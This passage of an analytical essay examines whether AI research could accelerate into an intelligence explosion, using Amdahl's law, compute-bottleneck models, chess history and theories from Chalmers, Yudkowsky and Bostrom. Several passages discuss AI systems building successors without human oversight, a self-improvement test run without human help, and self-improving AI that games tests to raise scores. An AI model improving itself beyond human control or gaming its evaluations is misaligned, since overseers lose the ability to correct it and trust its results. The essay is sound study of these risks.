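The estimates assume that each doubling of research produces the same number of doublings in efficiency. In a 1998 reply to critics of his ideas about the singularity, Vinge imagined a much worse relationship. He suggested a law that an analyst in 2050 might cite to explain why superhuman intelligence had never arrived: the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware.

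Under this law, each doubling of hardware adds the same amount to the effectiveness of software. If a million-fold improvement in hardware, or about 20 doublings, raises that effectiveness from 0 to 20, another million-fold improvement raises it only to 40. Engineers would keep buying faster machines, but their large projects would still fail. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted that he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software.

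The law would not necessarily stop the loop, either. If better software raised the percentage growth rate of hardware in proportion to the software's effectiveness, hardware would grow faster than exponentially but without a singularity, much as in Moravec's equation dA/dt = A(1 + log A). For growth to slow down, the difficulty of finding hardware improvements would also have to rise fast enough.

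Recent progress counts against Vinge's law on at least one measure. METR tracks the length of software tasks that leading AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. Tadepalli reports that this length doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and attributes 46% of the growth to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. Under the law, exponential growth in computing power should have added a fixed number of minutes each year. But the result depends on the choice of scale, as it does with chess ratings.

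Vinge said he would bet on his law if engineers kept building large systems by deterministic methods, and on the singularity if they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology. Engineers now train AI models instead of writing their rules by hand, so by his test the singularity looks more likely than it did in 1998.

### Physical limits

A computer can perform only so many operations a second, and many tasks need a minimum number of them. For example, no program can sort a list without reading every item. So there must be a limit to how much better software can achieve on fixed hardware. At that limit, the returns ratio is zero, because further research brings no gain.

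That limit may still be far away. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect it to be just above human ability, because they think people are only the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent beings possible. They also expect that training the first AI systems that can do all AI research will take far more computing power than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

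If software in the earlier example could reach at most a thousand times its starting efficiency, and the ratio stayed at 1.3 until then, efficiency would double ten times in under five and a half months. The ratio would more probably fall gradually as the best ideas ran out. Acceleration would end once the ratio fell below 1, even if software could still become many times more efficient.

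## Does the human share vanish or become the bottleneck?

If computers do 99% of the work of designing the next computer, how much the people who do the last 1% matter depends on whether computers could do that part too. If computers could do it almost as well, the team could drop the people with little loss, as the premise of displacement predicts. But if only people can do it, no design can be finished until they have done their part.

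To tell whether the human share has vanished or become the bottleneck, we can ask how much sooner the next computer would be ready if the people worked twice as fast. This is more informative than a record of who did how much work, which can look the same in both cases. Suppose the computers need one day for their part of a design. If an engineer then needs nine days for the rest, doubling the engineer's speed cuts the total from ten days to five and a half. If the engineer only spends ten minutes looking over the result, doubling the engineer's speed saves five minutes.

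### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole job. If computers do 90% of a job instantly and people take as long as before on the other 10%, the whole job gets ten times faster, and if computers do 99% of it instantly, it gets 100 times faster.

Computers are never quite instant. Let h be the share of the original working time that went on tasks only people can do, and let computers do everything else s times as fast as before. Then

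speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

| Computers' speed at their part | Speed-up if people keep 10% of the work | Speed-up if people keep 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 91 |
| Instant | 10 | 100 |

When people keep 10% of the work and computers do the rest 100 times as fast, people account for 92% of the time a design takes. Making the computers another ten times faster would save very little time, far less than giving them another nine percentage points of the work.

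The law assumes that people can't finish their part any faster. A company can sometimes hire more people, which helps if they can share the task, but not much if the task is a single decision about what the next computer should be for.

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. If AI did that 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to about 1.35 times. METR's figures for October implied a speed-up of about 1.7 times, so much of the gain probably came from AI helping people with the work they still did.

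### When people and machines need each other

Two inputs are complements if more of one is little use without more of the other, as with lorries and drivers, and substitutes if one can easily replace the other. In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used this distinction to work out when automation could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces the economics of the subject to that work. When tasks are complements, growth depends on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve, however good machines become at the rest.

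Whether the human share stalls the loop depends on whether machines keep taking over more tasks. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, an intelligence explosion is possible even though the tasks are complements and AI never takes over all of them. Amdahl's law gives a simple picture of why, since people's share of the original work can keep halving without reaching zero, and each halving doubles the limit on speed. If the share falls from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, the limit rises from 10 times to 20 and then to 40.

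Progress could then accelerate for years while people remained indispensable, contrary to the premise that computers displace them. But the speed would come from handing tasks over to computers, so progress would level off if the handover stopped. Chan and colleagues cite a model of both hardware and software in which fast enough automation can outpace such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow progress.

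Automation also creates new tasks, which the argument so far has left out by treating the list of tasks as fixed. Suppose computers take over 99 days of a 100-day design, and someone then has to spend four days checking their work. People now need five days per design instead of one, so the process can become at most 20 times faster instead of 100.

Some new tasks exist only because the old ones now take less work. In a typical research team, a senior scientist sets the direction and judges the results while others run experiments and write code. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, considers what happens when AI can do more of the routine work. A laboratory could employ fewer researchers, or it could take on more projects and need more judgement from everyone, and there is evidence for both. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses appear before job creation.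 If so, early cuts in a design team would be weak evidence that the human share of its work was falling to zero.

Engineers can also redesign a job to remove the human task, for example by replacing a review with an automatic test. New tasks can therefore raise or lower the limit, and anyone who expects computers to displace people has to argue that computers will learn the new tasks about as fast as they appear.

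Amdahl's law also applies to the system people are improving. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system whose running cost comes from two processes, only one of which AI can help to improve. If each accounts for half the cost, making that one almost free roughly doubles the system's efficiency, and further gains depend on the other. They call the result a growth spurt, and they expect AI to help most where people can easily check an improvement. A few years of rapid gains might therefore come from the part of the work that is easy to check.

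### What the loop might have to wait for

Training a leading AI model takes about three months, and *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) identifies this as the main delay in improving AI software. If a company spends nine months on research and three on training, eliminating the research time makes each round only four times as fast. Developers can avoid some of the wait by making training more efficient or by improving a model after its main training, which takes much less time. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much either method can help.

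Hardware takes longer. Davidson and colleagues say factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks but would need about a year to print as many chips as already exist. A new factory takes years to build. Developing a manufacturing process also requires physical experiments, as Jed said of Intel.

Adding researchers doesn't always shorten delays like these, because some steps can't start until others finish. Epoch AI describes a range of possible outcomes, from an explosion that the delays barely affect, to a slower explosion, to none at all.

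None of these delays keeps people involved for long. A training run continues while everyone is asleep, and concrete still takes time to set when robots build the factory. Such delays lengthen the generation time, so they affect whether gains are sustained, but they would do so even if no people were involved. A bottleneck can protect the human share only if it is something that people alone can supply, or that somebody has decided people alone may supply.

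Human review is the most obvious candidate for the bottleneck. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* assumes that every AI-assisted task a firm accepts needs a fixed amount of review. If reviewing a program takes an hour and writing it used to take five, each reviewer can approve at most five times as many programs as a programmer used to write, even if the AI writes them instantly. The limit rises only if reviews get shorter or people skip some of them.

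Judgement about which problems are worth solving is another candidate, since people still seem to be better at it. Cunningham and colleagues give AI's lack of such judgement as one reason human labour might become the bottleneck. This may be temporary, because it holds only while AI's judgement is worse than people's.

People also supply data. Chan and colleagues cite projections that text on the internet will grow too slowly to support the current rate of AI progress past 2028. Experts may also struggle to demonstrate tasks to an AI that is better at them. In programming and mathematics, models already learn from their own attempts because a computer can check whether an attempt worked, but biology may still need slow experiments.

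### Can more AI researchers make up for scarce chips?

Researchers argue most about computing power. AI companies find better methods largely by running experiments, which need chips. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that each thought 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much research labour. The researchers thought that computing power for experiments would probably become a bottleneck.

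How much 900 times the labour would achieve depends on how well labour can make up for chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard economic formula,

pace = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where K is computing power and L is research labour, both starting at 1. If ρ is below zero, they are complements and the pace has a ceiling. When ρ is −1, the formula is Amdahl's law with half the work left over. The table keeps computing power fixed.

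| ρ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 5 times | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 17 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 30 times | No ceiling |

Epoch AI had argued that limited computing power could stop a software-only explosion early. Studies of American factories imply a ρ of about −0.4 for workers and machines, and Epoch AI wrote that with a similar value, the explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Most estimates for other parts of the economy lie between −1.2 and −0.15.

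Forethought doubts that these figures apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to machines varied only about twofold, and nobody has tested the formula over a 900-fold range. They also describe what happens soon after a firm hires more workers. Over longer periods, firms find ways to make better use of whatever they have plenty of, and estimates of ρ rise towards zero. Fast-thinking AI might reorganise research in this way within days or weeks.

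The factory studies also measure the effect of more workers rather than cleverer ones. Eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI would improve if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times, which alone would equal the ceiling for American factories in the table. This is only a guess by eight people, but it fits the common experience that a good researcher wastes fewer experiments.

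The most important reply is that the supply of experiments isn't fixed, because if AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, and that better software doesn't increase their number because the largest models grow too. Forethought responds that software kept improving over the past decade even though the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments, as the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips.

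That response is effective against the view that nothing can replace large experiments. It is less effective against a milder version, because the number of researchers and the total supply of chips both grew over the same decade and could have made up for some of the loss.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate ρ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. A company that can easily substitute computing power for researchers should respond by buying far more of it per employee, and these companies did. Each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power went with a rise of about 2.6% in computing power per employee. On this measure, computing power and researchers are strong substitutes, and a software explosion is possible.

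They then assumed that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models. Those experiments had become more expensive, because the models had grown faster than chip prices had fallen. Under this assumption, the same data suggested that companies could hardly replace experiments with labour. If so, 900 times the labour would barely change the pace, and for an explosion to happen, software would have to be so easy to improve that human researchers could have set one off by themselves.

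The study has only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training. If that fraction changed much over the years, both results could be wrong, especially the second. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still described the findings as inconclusive.

The disagreement is mainly about whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that more research might improve the method. But small experiments may become less informative as the largest models grow.

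In the TasteVal experiments by Jaffe and Sherburn, better thinking replaced some computing power. But every experiment ran on a single chip, so the test can't show whether the winning ideas would work in a model thousands of times larger.

Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, so a shortage of chips would have little effect early in an explosion but might end it later. By the time labour has increased 900-fold, though, the exact value already matters, since progress would be 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 30 times as fast if ρ is 0. The author put the chance of a software explosion at 10% to 40%, defining one as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

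Who is right makes little difference to the premise of displacement. Whitfill and Wu's equations add human and AI researchers together as one quantity, labour. If labour is plentiful and chips are scarce, a few thousand people among millions of AI researchers matter even less than before. A shortage of chips could therefore slow the loop drastically without giving people anything to contribute.

### How people stopped adding strength in chess

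Chess players have worked with computers long enough to show how a human contribution can end. The world champion Garry Kasparov introduced a form of the game in which each player consults a chess program and then chooses the move. At the first event, in 1998, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov drew 3–3, both using Fritz 5, according to *The Rise and Fall*. Since both had the same help, their match couldn't show whether a person with a program was stronger than the program alone.

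Freestyle chess tournaments were a better test because anyone could enter with any combination of people and computers. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary PCs beat grandmasters who had far more powerful machines. Their skill was in running several programs and deciding which to trust.

By then computers were already stronger than people who played without help. According to Team Liquid, the last human win over a chess computer under regular competitive conditions also came in 2005, when Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz. So people still improved a computer's play after it could beat them, just as the engineer in the layout example could still help a computer that was better at layout.

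It is much harder to say when this stopped. Some accounts say that programs playing alone had overtaken the teams by 2014. As further evidence, they cite the best programs' current lead of about 800 Elo points over the best people, which means a person playing alone would score about one point in a hundred games. But to find out what a person adds to a team, we would have to compare the same program with and without a human partner.

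Few events since 2005 have allowed a fair comparison. Ozymandias (2019), writing on a forum for freestyle players, complains that the later tournaments, including ones in 2014 and 2017, had different formats and came too rarely to continue the earlier series. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* describes using strong programs to grade every move. This avoids the need for matches, but the programs grade differently. For the same position, Stockfish tends to report an advantage 50% to 60% larger than Rybka does. A program also can't easily recognise a human idea that is better than its own.

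The human contribution at ordinary playing speeds had probably become very small by the mid-2010s, roughly a decade after the amateurs' win, though nobody has established the year. Any contribution also gets harder to detect as play approaches perfection, because more games end in draws whatever the human partner does.

Computer design differs from chess in ways that should keep people useful for longer. Chess has one task, choosing a move, so a program that is better at this is better at the whole game. The rules never change and everyone agrees on what winning means. Designers have to decide what a new computer should be good at, and they get new tasks whenever the technology changes. They also depend on customers, factories and physical tests, while a chess program can play itself millions of times a day.

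Some of these differences could disappear. If AI learns to set goals as well as people do, nothing else about design guarantees people a role. The change could also happen faster in AI research than it did in chess, because AI research has feedback that chess lacks.

### Leaving slowly or all at once

In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tyler predicts that people will review code less and less often until they are no longer involved, without any sudden speed-up. Tyler is responding to a more abrupt picture, and quotes two people who hold it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that AI might go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in "perhaps a matter of days rather than years". Yudkowsky thought that an AI might make a huge jump in intelligence after passing some threshold. On either account, people would go from important to irrelevant before they had time to reduce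 their reviews.

Tyler's conclusion depends on how long the reviews take compared with the work. Suppose machines work for 30 days and then wait a day for a review, so people account for about 3% of the time. If the machines become 100 times as fast, the same work takes about seven hours, but the review still takes a day. People now account for 77% of the time, and removing them would make progress more than four times as fast. To keep the wait at 3%, reviewers would have to let the machines do 100 times as much work between reviews, so people's exit is smooth only if their trust grows as fast as the machines' speed.

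A steady handover of work to computers can also speed up progress suddenly. If computers take over one percentage point of the work each month and do that work instantly, Amdahl's limit on the overall speedup takes 50 months to rise from 1 to 2. Between the 90th month and the 99th it rises from 10 to 100, and a month later people don't limit the pace at all. In practice, training times and scarce chips would prevent most of that final jump.

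Davidson and colleagues measure the handover by comparing how much faster AI would improve with 1% more people and with 1% more AI. The handover begins when the extra AI has a tenth of the effect of the extra people, and ends when it has nine tenths. They think it could last from months to decades and could make progress twice or 100 times as fast. The evidence doesn't support a narrower range. But they expect the delays in every loop to rule out an extremely sudden change.

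### Reasons to keep people in the loop

Clemmensen treated removing the human partner as a choice, and some AI researchers now argue for keeping people involved. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, propose that developers build AI specifically to do research with people, from picking problems to analysing errors. They call this co-improvement and think it would be faster and safer than trying to remove people as soon as possible.

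Weston and Foerster argue that research would go faster with people and AI working together, because they are good at different things and AI isn't yet ready to do the research alone. Past breakthroughs took a lot of human effort and involved many dead ends. They expect that AI would become a better research partner if companies trained and tested it for that, as it became better at coding when companies concentrated on coding.

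They offer no experiment comparing the two approaches. Anthropic's experience supports them for now, since the company nearly doubled its pace while using AI mainly as an assistant. But they also expect AI to surpass people in more and more respects. If that happens, the argument from speed will eventually fail, as it did in chess, and keeping people involved will slow the work.

Safety is a reason to keep people doing some of the research even when computers could do it better. People who take part in each step can notice that research is heading somewhere harmful, or that a system has the wrong goal. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. For example, a final reviewer who hasn't worked on a system for years may be unable to tell whether it is safe.

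It is also a reason to slow the loop deliberately. In September, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which followed in November, lists a speed limit on recursive self-improvement among five principles for new laws. A company that develops a much more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait.

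A legally required wait sets a minimum time between generations. If a new model has to wait 90 days before it can help build its successor, and the successor takes three months to train, each generation takes about six months, so two fit into a year instead of four. The company could keep training models during the wait, but only with help from older ones. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their successors without human intervention or understanding. They can't do this yet, but may be able to soon.

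Anthropic has set itself a wait of only 14 days, The Straits Times reports. The company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This is some evidence that people can use a delay well.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how long the proposals would delay AI progress. In the median projection from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, a 60- to 90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company keeps to it throughout. All of these figures are very uncertain.

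Lifland supports the idea but wants a much longer wait, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The wait could also be easy to avoid. It would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might improve its models in many steps, each too small to count. Lifland's projection generously assumes that the wait applies to every step.

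## What models of an intelligence explosion assume

Good's explosion begins with a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Later writers have proposed other starting points, but most also say little about the period when people and computers design things together. We can compare these models by what starts the explosion, whether people still contribute afterwards, whether ability is treated as a single number, and whether the feedback loop runs inside one project or through the whole economy.

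### What has to happen first

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers begins with a machine more intelligent than any person. If people designed this machine, it can design something better than people can, and therefore something better than itself. Its successor can do the same. Enough rounds of this produce a superintelligence, a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

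Each round of improvement depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs one 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first machine. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine exceeds the first machine's intelligence by more than about 21%.

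Chalmers thinks that a 10% gain would more likely lead to gains well above 10%. He points out that a relatively small difference in ability separated Alan Turing, who designed a computer, from an average person, who designs nothing of importance. But the thesis concerns how well the product can design its own successor, and the first computers could not design anything.

Chalmers's 2012 reply to commentators, also called *The Singularity*, includes a parody suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. If we could train a superteacher, better at teaching than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. One weakness is that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Designing AI may be different, but defenders of the intelligence explosion argument have to show that it is. Chalmers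 thinks the argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on it.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that an explosion could start from far less than Good assumed. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any knowledge of computer science. A machine might therefore start an explosion while it was still worse than people at computer science, if it tried many more ideas and used each improvement to find the next. Natural selection, by contrast, could not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose later mutations.

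A machine could also be too weak to start an intelligence explosion. Mice would do no better than chance at redesigning mice, and human scientists might have to keep improving an AI until it could do computer science itself. Yudkowsky's median guess was that an explosion needs a machine much more capable than an improved optimising compiler but much less capable than a "fast parallel von Neumann", a machine with the abilities of the mathematician John von Neumann that works faster and on many problems at once. He guessed this mostly because he didn't know what lies between the two.

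For Yudkowsky, the main unknown is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divided the problem differently:

dI/dt = O/R.

I is intelligence, O is optimization power (the skilled effort that goes into improving the system), and R is recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). People supply most of the effort at first. Human-level AI would attract more money and researchers, and eventually the AI would supply most of the effort itself. Bostrom called this point the crossover and expected growth to speed up after it.

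In the equation, feedback strengthens steadily as AI supplies a larger share of the effort, with no sudden change at the crossover, where that share reaches half. If people supply nine units of effort, AI supplies one, and recalcitrance stays the same, doubling the AI's contribution makes progress 10% faster. The same doubling makes progress 50% faster if AI supplies half of the effort, and 90% faster if it supplies nine tenths.

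The equation also can't be used for prediction unless someone can estimate recalcitrance in advance. The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold while the rate of improvement stayed the same, which shows that chips became much harder to improve, but we could work that out only afterwards. Bostrom gave some reasons to expect recalcitrance to fall when AI is near human level, such as a store of text that a capable AI could suddenly learn from. That gain happens only once, and language models have probably had much of it already.

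Eth and Davidson start from a more precise assumption, that AI can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. They argue that soon afterwards, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Their model assumes that AI replaces human researchers completely and that hardware stays fixed, so the only feedback loop left is AI improving its own software. They expect that in reality hardware would improve too.

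| Model | What starts the explosion | People's part afterwards | How it treats ability | Where the loop runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | A machine more intelligent than any person | None needed | As one number, then as several linked abilities | Through a line of machines, each designing the next |
| Yudkowsky | Each improvement leads to more than one other | None needed | As problem-solving across many fields | Probably inside one project |
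| Bostrom | AI near human level, then the crossover | A shrinking share of the effort | As one number | Mostly inside one project, with help from outside |
| Eth and Davidson | AI does all AI research | None | As the efficiency of software | In software, on existing chips |

### Either side of the threshold

Yudkowsky illustrates his threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Physicists use k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces this way. Fermi's team raised k by pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages. At first, the number of neutrons rose after each pull and then levelled off. After the last pull, k was 1.0006, and the number doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

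In AI, k is the number of further improvements each improvement leads to. Yudkowsky sketches three cases. If k is well below 1, self-improvement soon fizzles out. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth gradually, as new technology has always done in the world economy. If k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, the result is an intelligence explosion.

Below the threshold, the loop can still multiply the progress that people make. Suppose that people make ten improvements a month, and that each improvement lets computers find k more before it goes out of date. If k is 0.5, the ten lead to five more, which lead to two and a half, and so on, for a total of 20. The total is the people's contribution divided by 1 − k, so progress is twice as fast as with people alone when k is 0.5, ten times as fast when it is 0.9 and 100 times as fast when it is 0.99.

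In all three cases, every improvement traces back to human work, and progress would die out if people stopped. Once k passes 1, progress would continue without them. By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's speed-up of about 1.7 times, as estimated from METR's figures, corresponds to a k of about 0.4.

Growth can be slow even when the multiplication factor, k, is above 1. The reaction in Fermi's reactor took two minutes to double because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that are released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same k, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. *Why AI may not foom*, a 2012 blog post, argues that the comparison with a reactor is therefore a poor guide to how quickly an AI would improve. Yudkowsky's explosion requires a high k and also requires each improvement to lead to the next one quickly, as it might if an AI could rewrite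 its own software without waiting for a new chip factory.

### Is there a clean start?

In her Planned Obsolescence post on delegating research to AI, Ajeya Cotra objects to the usual picture of AI progress, in which people do all the research until they build a superintelligence that then does all of it. If people instead hand over more of the work to each generation of models, progress could be very fast well before AI can do all the research by itself, and milestones would arrive sooner than the pace of past human research suggests.

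The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2022 that improving AI is one job among many. If AI is getting better at most jobs, then by default it should become useful for AI research at about the same time as for other skilled work. He guessed that AI would surpass people at 15% to 60% of tasks before it did so at AI research, but called the numbers made up. Even within AI research, it would take over some parts while people still added value in others. He expected the resulting speedup in research to happen over years rather than days or decades.

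Genewein and colleagues also describe partial forms of the loop, such as AI that produces training data for its successors. They expect the effect to be largest if AI can do all the research, but doubt that human-level AI will bring one sudden jump.

However, people who expect a threshold can point out that the reaction in Fermi's reactor went from levelling off to growing by itself after only a slight rise in k. Yudkowsky also expects k to be unusually high for AI, because an AI could improve the intelligence it uses to make discoveries. People have used farming, science and computers to make further discoveries, but have never been able to use those discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons.

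Supporters also compare people with chimpanzees. Fairly small changes to the brain let people do every science, without a separate adaptation for astronomy or economics, and a similar change in AI might open up many fields at once. *Why AI may not foom* replies that hunter-gatherers had much the same brains as modern engineers but built nothing like modern technology. Much of the gap between people and chimpanzees may therefore come from education and accumulated knowledge, which would make the gap weaker evidence for a threshold in intelligence.

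In 2022 Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, wrote that the two of them might have confused this threshold with the one for self-improvement. He also thought self-improvement looked harder to start in a large, opaque model than in a cleanly designed program, so AI might pass some other threshold first. This view fits today's models better but is harder to test, because research could speed up smoothly until AI reached a threshold that nobody had identified.

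Part of the dispute is about whether to count improvements made by people and AI together or only those made by AI alone. Christiano thought that people and AI together would get more than one further improvement from each improvement long before any takeoff. Yudkowsky's most explosive case concerns what an AI can do without waiting for anyone else. People and computers together could pass the threshold of one further improvement per improvement years before a computer did so alone.

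METR's findings favour Christiano and Cotra's view of the early stages. Progress at Anthropic sped up a great deal while its researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, so a speed-up doesn't require AI that can do everything. But the findings don't rule out a threshold, because the arithmetic above also allows such a speed-up below one.

Christiano predicted that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems will be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, and probably about a trillion. If AI made AI research several times as fast while it was still of little use elsewhere, that would be evidence for a threshold specific to AI research. The prediction is hard to check precisely, because users can get much more value from an AI system than they pay for it.

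A more direct test would be for a company to let each new model work on its own software for several months, with a fixed number of chips and no human help. k is below 1 if the gains fade, and above 1 if each gain keeps leading to more. A steady rise in k from one model to the next would support Christiano and Cotra's view, while a jump from well below 1 to well above it would support a threshold. The test would be dangerous with a model whose k might be above 1, unless the company could stop the process as reliably as Fermi's control rod could stop his reactor.

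### Is ability a single number?

*Against the singularity hypothesis* notes that anyone who predicts a singularity has to name a quantity whose growth will accelerate. The usual choice is general intelligence, the I in Bostrom's equation. But Bostrom doesn't define it in a way that lets anyone measure it, and whether growth accelerates can depend on the measure.

The same progress in chess can be linear in Elo rating and exponential in odds. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so a program that gains 50 points a year improves its odds against the original version by 33% a year. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord finds no agreement on which measure is more natural.

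The choice of scale matters because people cite performance records as evidence about returns. Yudkowsky notes that a fixed chess program needs exponentially more computing power for its Elo rating to rise linearly. On the odds scale, each doubling of computing power multiplies the program's strength by about the same factor, although the Elo ratings make it look as if returns are severely diminishing.

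A calculation in *Why AI may not foom* has the same problem. The calculation is for an AI in 2080 that is as good at AI research as all the world's researchers together. If its software is the product of 80 years of research and the AI adds another year's worth each year, its ability grows by about 1.3% a year and takes over half a century to double. This assumes that ability is proportional to years of research. If a year of research instead triples the efficiency of software, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for the past decade, the same AI doubles its efficiency in less than eight months.

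Chalmers acknowledges that his argument would fail on some measures of intelligence. If intelligence rises from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16, it doubles at each step. The base-2 logarithms of those numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so on that scale the gains shrink from 100% to 50% to 33%. He responds by using only measures that fit our ordinary idea of intelligence, but people could disagree about which ones do.

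Whether growth is singular depends less on the scale used to measure it, but Ord points out that some measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose that an AI fails once in 10 tasks, then once in 100, then once in 1,000. If it eventually stops failing, the average number of tasks between failures becomes infinite, but its reliability has only risen from 90% to 100%. Ord thinks that the length of tasks AI can complete, as METR measures it, is a little like this. Even an infinite length would mean only that AI could do that kind of task perfectly, and it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

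The most useful measure for the loop is how much sooner a better system produces the next improvement. Eth and Davidson come close to this by measuring software efficiency, but they suspect new abilities have mattered even more. For example, researchers turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT by training it to hold a helpful conversation, and that improvement is hard to quantify.

### When one ability explodes without the others

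Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't need a single measure of intelligence. If some ability, such as programming, improves itself in a loop, other abilities will explode too, provided that they keep rising with it. Chalmers suspects that enough abilities would keep rising to make the explosion interesting, but he finds this more plausible for science than for happiness.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that the link is missing for most abilities. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An AI that improves itself inside a data centre can only optimise for tests, so its scores might rise sharply while its usefulness in the world hardly changed. Reed cites a programming benchmark on which the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders had passed.

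Reed thinks AI gets good at what it can practise. Language models learned programming partly from enormous numbers of finished programs, but for most work the internet has only descriptions and advice. Predicting the words in a president's biography doesn't teach a model how to win an election. Better learning methods can make more of scarce data, but can't help if the data don't exist. Simulations don't solve the problem either, because an AI can't simulate a market without already knowing what its customers want. Reed concludes that AI will have to learn most skills slowly, through use in the economy.

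This objection applies more to the claim that automated research will soon produce superintelligence at everything than to the loop itself. Much AI research consists of programming and experiments, which give quick and fairly clear results. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-generated proof about an equation for fluid flow and an AI's translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. Computers can check much of the work in these fields too. AI could therefore improve rapidly at making better AI while remaining poor at politics or running a company.

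Reed's objection does apply to the parts of the loop where researchers have no clear test of success, such as deciding which problem is worth solving. An AI could also get around the lack of data if it learned quickly enough on the job. Reed doubts that automated researchers could develop this ability without a wide variety of real problems to test it on. But the ability wouldn't have to be perfect, and companies already have customers who bring their models new problems every day. So even if Reed is right that AI needs contact with the economy, that may not make progress slow.

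### One project or the whole economy

Whether one project can pull ahead depends partly on how easily discoveries spread. Yudkowsky compares countries with species. When he wrote in 2013, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily adopt knowledge that others had produced. Chimpanzees could not adopt the genes that made our ancestors more intelligent, so they fell further behind.

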